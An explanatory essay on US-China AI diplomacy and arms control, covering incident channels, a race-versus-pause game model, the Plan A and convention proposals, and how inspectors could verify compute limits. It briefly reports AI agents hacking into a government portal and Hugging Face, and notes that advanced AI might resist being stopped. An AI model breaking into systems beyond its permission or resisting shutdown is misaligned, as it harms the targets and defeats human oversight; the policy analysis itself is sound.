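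AI differs from earlier dangerous technologies because software can be copied. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. The bomb still wasn't ready until 1949, because Soviet engineers had to build reactors and make the plutonium. A country that stole an AI model would need only the chips to run it. Copying also complicates disarmament. Navies in the 1920s could watch each other scrap battleships, but deleting a model proves little when another copy may exist.

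The talks that led to the 1972 US-Soviet arms agreements took two and a half years, more than four times as long as the average American lead over China in AI. Missiles with several warheads had begun to undermine the limits before the two countries signed them. An AI agreement that names particular models or abilities could be out of date before it takes effect, so it would need a way to change its limits without a new treaty each time.

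Missiles can explode by accident, and the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens, but neither weapon could form plans or resist attempts to stop it, as an advanced AI might. This gives rivals a stronger common interest than the battleship builders had, because each has reason to fear its own system as well as the other's. It also makes an agreement harder to design. Governments could check the 1972 missile limits by counting missiles, but two governments could keep every limit in an AI treaty and still lose control of a system that the treaty allowed.

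## Can the United States and China agree on limits and check them?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not agreed to limit AI development. Inspectors could probably check whether both countries were complying with a limit on the largest training runs, though some of the tools they need don't exist yet and checking will get harder as AI becomes cheaper to train. The political obstacles are larger. Trump opposes international limits, and any deal would have to settle whether the United States keeps its lead.

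### Three kinds of agreement

Governments can agree to contact each other in an emergency, to follow rules on how they use AI, or to limit what they develop. These agreements differ in how much each side has to find out about the other. A hotline only requires each side to answer, but a limit on training is worth little unless each side knows roughly what is happening in the other's data centres.

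| Kind of agreement | What exists | Can each side check? |
|---|---|---|
| Contact in emergencies | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Partly: a government notices if nobody answers, but not if its rival hides an incident |
| Rules on use | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons (November 2024) and, according to Bessent, human involvement in major military actions (November 2026) | Hardly, because both sides keep their command systems secret |
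| Limits on development | Nothing | Partly, for large data centres |

### Contact in emergencies

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements of the dialogue and the channel after the Washington summit in September 2026. The White House described a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council described the same arrangements but used "AI" instead of "SI" for both.

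Neither text defines an incident. American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), but even that description leaves hard cases. OpenAI's agents have hacked into an Australian government portal (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). If American AI agents did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation. But Washington can only explain what it knows, and OpenAI itself was slow to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

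Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Officials were due to work out the channel's details in Shenzhen on 19 November. Neither government appears to have since announced that the channel is open.

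The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year. They also have trade to discuss. AsiaOne reports that planned tariff cuts still await a final decision, and the trade truce expires on 10 January. The United States, which is hosting the summit, has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, according to Stan. The meeting therefore seems more likely to produce working rules for the channel than a limit on development.

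The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. They can draw on years of unofficial talks. Tsinghua University's CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of discussions on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. The two institutions have published reports on terminology, which matters when two governments have to agree on what an incident is.

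### Rules on use

The agreement between Biden and Xi in November 2024 covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 Shenzhen agreement sounds much broader, but its scope is unclear. Bessent first told CNBC that people should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover a drone choosing its target. Later in the interview, he described an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general could satisfy that version by approving an attack and leaving every later decision to machines.

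VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". The passage quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) is about security risks from AI in general and does not mention military decisions.

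Both armed forces are also investing in automation. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He wants governments to define which decisions people must make. A vague promise may still help officers who want to keep people in charge, but neither government could rely on it in a crisis because neither can see how the other's command software works.

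### Trump and Xi on limits

In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI". Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, had written in September that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But Trump sounded more flexible after meeting Xi, when, according to Frudd, he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. The statements are compatible if Trump means that each country should regulate its own companies lightly, without an international body.

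Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends "AI safety in parallel", which he considers modest but vital. If each government made its own developers more careful, both countries would be safer from accidents without having to inspect each other. This helps most with dangers a government fears from its own AI, but it does little for a government rushing because it fears its rival's AI, since that government needs to know what the rival is doing.

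Xi talks about international rules more readily than Trump does. In the summer he called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he told a Shanghai conference in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. A year earlier his premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

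These Chinese proposals are mostly about who gets AI and who writes the rules, and none would limit how powerful a model may become. They also suit China commercially, because its companies publish most of the leading open-weight models and would gain users. Open-weight models would make a limit harder to enforce, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Xi's call for monitoring and early warning is more promising, because it overlaps with the incident channel that Washington has already accepted.

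### When a pause serves both sides

Critics of a moratorium say that each country is better off racing whatever the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, uses a simple game to show when this is false. Two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and the result depends on four quantities:

- **The capability gap, Δ,** is how far the leader is ahead.
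- **The winner's advantage, W,** is how much a state loses if its rival wins safely, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C,** is how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe victory would be.
- **Uncertainty, σ,** is how much luck affects who wins.

A state's own safe victory is worth 1 to it, its rival's safe victory is worth 1 − W, and both sides lose C in a catastrophe. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses gets a capability boost of 0.15, but if it wins, its AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

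Take two level rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises to 82%, and its payoff is

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

That is about 0.57 if C = 1 and 0.45 if C = 2. Racing alone is therefore the better choice when C = 1 but not when C = 2, and the two choices are equally good at about C = 1.6.

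In general, let q be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

C ≥ Wq(1 − exp(−B))/0.15 − 1.

If its rival races, it should pause only when

C ≥ 0.85Wq(exp(B) − 1)/0.15 − 1,

which is a much higher bar. These formulas give four possible situations, for which the table uses the preprint's names. The numbers are for W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

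| Gap (leader's chance of winning) | Preemption: both race | Trust: both race or both pause | Subversion: leader pauses, follower races | Safe Harmony: both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (50%) | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 (73%) | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 (88%) | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A wider gap makes a pause harder for the follower to accept. Evenly matched rivals can sustain a pause once C reaches 1.6, but at a gap of 0.2 the follower races until C reaches 3.6, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. The large lead Washington wants would therefore make a Chinese pause less likely. But a leader that is far ahead needs less trust, because it will pause on its own at a lower value of C.

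A pause is easier when the prize is smaller or luck plays a larger role. For evenly matched rivals, reducing the prize, W, from 1 to 0.7 lowers the minimum C for a joint pause from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the role of luck, σ, has the same effect. This agrees with the older models of racing, in which luck and low enmity make teams more careful.

The model makes the odd assumption that a pause solves the alignment problem, since a state that pauses can still win and its superintelligence is then completely safe. Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic, because AI that is already ahead of safety research remains dangerous during a pause until the research catches up. If AI is ahead by one year of full-speed progress and safety research moves at half that speed, the pause has to last two years.

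The preprint also treats σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but its formulas assume that somebody always wins. A government that thought superintelligence might be impossible would therefore have less to gain from racing than these numbers suggest.

In practice, the outcome depends on how large leaders think C is. The preprint argues that leaders are taking the danger more seriously, and cites open letters, opinion polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in November 2026 Bessent summed up the race by saying "We must stay ahead." Public opinion may have moved further than the White House. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She is only one legislator, far from a majority, though her party won the midterm elections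 in November.

### Two plans for a deal

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, published a detailed plan for a deal in July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation in the form of a story, which the group calls Plan A. The American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The United States makes wise choices throughout, while China cheats whenever cheating would pay. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains how the deal would work:

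1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They find out where nearly all existing chips are.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which inspectors from the other country can visit.
4. They set a ceiling on how capable AI may be, and raise it at the same time in both countries.
5. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use it to work on alignment.

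Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would still train and sell models below the ceiling. The plan relies mainly on keeping those models in guarded data centres with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. It does not rely on the models having the right aims.

The deal's proponents want it to be temporary because they expect it to break down eventually. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. A secret project would also become more dangerous with time, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups build what now takes a huge data centre. These are good reasons to use the time well, but they also mean that alignment researchers would have a deadline.

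William MacAskill's 2026 proposal for a global convention leaves most decisions until later. Governments would agree in advance on a threshold that marks the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Once AI crossed that threshold, the United States would briefly pause frontier development while countries met to write treaties on the problems ahead.

The convention requires less today, so it is easier to accept. It would also include countries that would be little more than observers under Plan A. But delegates would have to quickly settle questions that usually take years, and they would struggle to check compliance with whatever they agreed. Alexander estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare, so a convention that began without it would have to rely on promises. Developing that technology now would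 help both plans.

Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* raises a political objection to Plan A that better inspections cannot answer. Friedman points out that the plan attracts China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington would probably reject a deal for those reasons. But a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, when restraint works, the follower keeps racing until it draws level. An American government that cares more about its lead than about the danger will find neither arrangement attractive.

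The United States may lose its lead anyway. China has recently been about seven months behind, and a president who expected that gap to close could trade the lead for safety while it was still worth something. Alexander thinks China might agree if it expected to stay behind, since an enforced tie is better than losing.

### How inspectors could check a limit

Most proposals would check computing power rather than software. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI requires it.

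#### Declaring data centres

Each government would give the other a list of its large AI data centres, with their locations, the number and type of chips, and their electricity supply. Inspectors could compare the list with satellite images, construction permits and power use. The list is valuable even if the other side doesn't believe it, because any undeclared site is then a breach in itself, and nobody has to prove what it was computing.

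#### Counting chips

Inspectors at the few factories that make advanced AI chips, such as those of TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, could count new chips and track them to data centres. For older chips, they would need sales records and visits. Ordinary people would hardly notice these checks, because the chips cost far more than a phone or laptop. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the price of an Nvidia H100 at $40,000 and adds that hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute, because they have too little memory and exchange data too slowly.

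A chip could also report roughly where it is. A trusted computer sends it a message, and the chip replies with a signature made with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The key is the weak point, because anyone who extracted it could answer for a chip that was somewhere else.

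#### Checking what the chips compute

The same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and inspectors can't tell which is happening just by counting chips. They have two main ways to find out.

Inspectors can check which model a data centre is running by repeating part of its work. The data centre records what went into its chips and what came out, and gives the inspectors a digital fingerprint of the record, which would no longer match if anyone later changed the record. The inspectors then pick a few samples at random and rerun them on a machine that both sides trust. If the data centre was running an approved model, the results should match. Rerunning so few samples takes little computing power, and the machine can show whether the results match without revealing the model to the inspectors.

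The two countries can also limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips used only to answer questions exchange very little by comparison. Slow connections would therefore make large training runs impractical without hindering most ordinary use.

These methods still need engineering work and tests against people who are trying to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh note that the petition "Pacing the Frontier" asks the American government to support an international effort to build such tools. That effort would not commit either country to a limit.

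#### Finding hidden sites

Intelligence agencies can look for buildings with unusual cooling equipment or power lines, question defectors and follow the movements of engineers. If factory records show a million chips and inspectors can find only 900,000, the agencies also know to look for the other 100,000. Several independent methods are much better than one, because a cheat has to defeat them all. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of finding a secret site, the site would have a 12.5% chance of escaping all three.

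#### Responding to breaches

If a country has 10 million chips and its records are 99% accurate, 100,000 chips may be unaccounted for. Someone has to decide whether a gap like that is a mistake or a sign of a secret project, because treating every gap as cheating would destroy the agreement and ignoring them all would make it useless.

A sensible agreement would therefore set out a series of responses in advance. One side could ask for an explanation, then demand an inspection within a few days, then suspend its own obligations. The last resort is the threat to sabotage or destroy the other side's data centres, which both *AI 2040* and MAIM include. That threat has the same weaknesses as in MAIM, but it is easier to justify against a government that has broken a written promise than against one doing legal research.

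### A training limit in numbers

Suppose the two governments ban training runs of more than 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about what Epoch AI estimates xAI used for Grok 4. An H100-class chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. To reach the limit in 100 days, a developer needs

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 million seconds) ≈ 145,000 chips.

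A project with 145,000 AI chips would use about 200 megawatts, as much as a small city, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. At $40,000 each, the chips would cost $5.8 billion. Such a project would be difficult to hide from a determined intelligence agency.

But algorithms improve. If their efficiency triples every year, a developer can build an equally capable model three years later with 1/27 of the computation.

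| Case | Chips | Power | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, 100 days | 145,000 | 200 MW | $5.8 billion |
| Three years later, 100 days | 5,400 | 7.5 MW | $210 million |
| Three years later, one year | 1,500 | 2 MW | $60 million |

A 7.5-megawatt site could be part of an ordinary factory or office complex. A developer willing to wait could hide its work even more easily (last row). If the limit stayed at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the developer could even train the more efficient model legally, because it would need only about 1.9 × 10²⁵.

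The governments could lower the limit by two thirds each year to keep pace, but inspectors would then have to watch many more sites, including university laboratories and companies that are not involved in frontier AI. The example depends on the assumed rate of progress. If efficiency improved by only half each year, a developer would still need about 43,000 chips and 60 megawatts after three years.

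### The main objections

**Secret sites.** *Plan A* estimates that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* gives the median estimate as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about ten times the number of chips in the example above. That many H100s would use 2 gigawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a secret project using them would need less power, though still a great deal.

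The paper responds that the estimate leaves out the chance of finding the project later. It also calculates that a hidden project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, partly because its researchers would have to rediscover methods that the deal had kept other developers from pursuing. But the paper acknowledges that members of its team disagreed about covert projects and that they remain very uncertain. The estimate also assumes that the deal begins before AI has automated much of AI research. A project that started with better AI could progress much faster, which is an argument for an early deal.

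**Better algorithms.** A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement argued that limits on giant data centres would not prevent extinction, because researchers would probably discover and publish a method that works on modest hardware. He wanted legal penalties for spreading new knowledge about AI, like the restrictions on nuclear weapons research. Others replied that Plan A already tries to slow such research, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. If secrecy meant that only Washington and Beijing knew an extremely efficient method, each would also be tempted to use it at a small hidden site, and neither could check on the other.

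Another reader estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. If this is right, a limit on computing power would also slow the algorithmic improvements that undermine the limit, and the example above is too pessimistic. Nobody has tested this under a real limit.

The opposite approach would be to restrict the number of chips and leave algorithms alone. One contributor to the project thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years by itself. *Additional research for Plan A* concedes that limiting chips would be easier to enforce and would answer a criticism by Tom Davidson, who studies the intelligence explosion. Davidson compares Plan A's growing stock of chips to dry tinder, because if the deal collapsed, both countries could quickly use all those chips to race. Fewer chips would mean fewer benefits from AI in the meantime, and companies that have spent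 hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres would fight the idea.

Coe and Vaynman found that fear of revealing weaknesses prevents many arms control agreements. Inspections of AI data centres could raise the same fear, because the centres hold the weights of valuable models, customers' private data and sometimes military work. An inspector who learned how a model was trained could save a rival months of research, and anyone allowed inside might also learn how to sabotage the building.

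Inspectors may not need to see any of this, because they can count chips and measure power without opening a file, and rerun samples on a sealed machine that reports only whether the results match. Military computing is harder. If governments exempted it, they could move forbidden training to a military site, and if they didn't, their armed forces would probably object to the whole deal. They could compromise by allowing each country a small, fixed number of exempt chips, too few for a large training run. But as the worked example shows, a number that is safe today may be too large in three years.

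Plan A deals with commercial secrets more radically, by making AI research public. Inspectors would then have less to steal, and no company could hide a dangerous discovery. But American developers would lose most of their advantage in methods, which strengthens Friedman's political objection.
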